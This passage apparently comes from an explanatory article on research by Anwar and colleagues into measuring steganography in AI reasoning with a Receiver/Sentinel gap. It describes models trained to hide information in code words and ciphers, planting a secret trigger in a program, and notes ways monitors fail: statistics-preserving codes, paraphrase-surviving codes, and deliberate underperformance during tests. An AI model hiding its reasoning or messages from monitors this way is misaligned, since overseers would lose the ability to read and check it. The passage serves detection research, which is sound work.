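The researchers then trained models to track a series of coin flips using code words, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. When the Receiver used four code words and the Sentinel had learned none, the normalized gap was 0.92. The gap was 0.29 when the Sentinel knew two of the four words, and about zero when the Receiver and Sentinel were the same model. In a third test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while it planted a secret trigger in a program. Its advantage over the Sentinels in recovering the trigger from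 the reasoning grew as it received more training examples.

There was also no positive gap when any reader could understand the message. One model learned to write summaries of loan applications in a positive or negative tone, depending on the applicant's nationality. An untrained Sentinel and the trained model both predicted the loan decisions from the summaries with 88% accuracy. The measure therefore doesn't count this signal as steganography, although a bank's auditor would want to find it.

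The tests are better evidence that the measure's logic is sound than that it would be useful against a capable model. The letter code and the cipher produced visibly odd text, which a perplexity monitor would probably flag anyway. None of the three main tests used a scheme that preserves the text's normal statistics, where an alternative to perplexity would be most valuable.

The choice of Sentinel can also cause false alarms. If the Sentinel is less capable than the Receiver, it may fail to use open reasoning, and the gap between them will look like a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several Sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is stronger evidence. A Sentinel can also become better at decoding, as in the coin-flip test, where giving it more time to reason reduced the gap.

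The test can also miss a hidden message if the auditor chooses a task that the message wouldn't help with. When the letter code left numbers readable, for instance, the gap was near zero for solving mathematics problems but large for finding remarks about being tested. A model could also perform badly on purpose during the test, or save the information for later.

Anwar and colleagues describe a different check that Anthropic has used. One copy of a base model is trained on another model's original reasoning, and a second copy is trained on paraphrases of it. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have carried hidden information. But this check can also miss messages, because some codes survive paraphrasing, and raise false alarms, because a poor paraphrase can remove legitimate steps.

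### Tests of a stricter monitor

An audit of authorship detectors should use new texts that people write under supervision, because nobody can be sure who wrote recent texts from the internet, and models may have memorized older ones. The auditors would recruit many kinds of writers and have current models imitate each group. They could start from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that already tests three commercial detectors on AI text that imitates particular authors. The auditors would set the thresholds in advance and report false alarms separately for each group. To be 95% confident that a group's false alarm rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 independent texts from that group and get no false alarms.

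If one detector kept false alarms below 1% for every group and still caught most of the imitations, a stricter monitor would be a practical answer to disguise. If it caught hardly any imitations of some groups, the auditors would need to try other detectors before concluding that the imitations overlap with those groups' real writing. If every good detector failed on the same groups, an operator would need other evidence, such as drafts or account records, to catch the imitations without accusing the people they imitate.

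For hidden reasoning, researchers could create the missing reference. They would take reasoning samples from a model whose sampler they control, hide known messages in half of them with a perfectly secure scheme, and leave the rest unchanged. Each message would help with a task the researchers chose. Auditors who didn't know which samples contained messages would measure the gap with several capable Sentinels. If the gap were positive only in samples with messages, that would show that the method can detect what a perplexity monitor can't. If the gaps were similar in both halves, that would mean the method was measuring differences in ability, and that a stricter alarm would mostly flag harmless reasoning.
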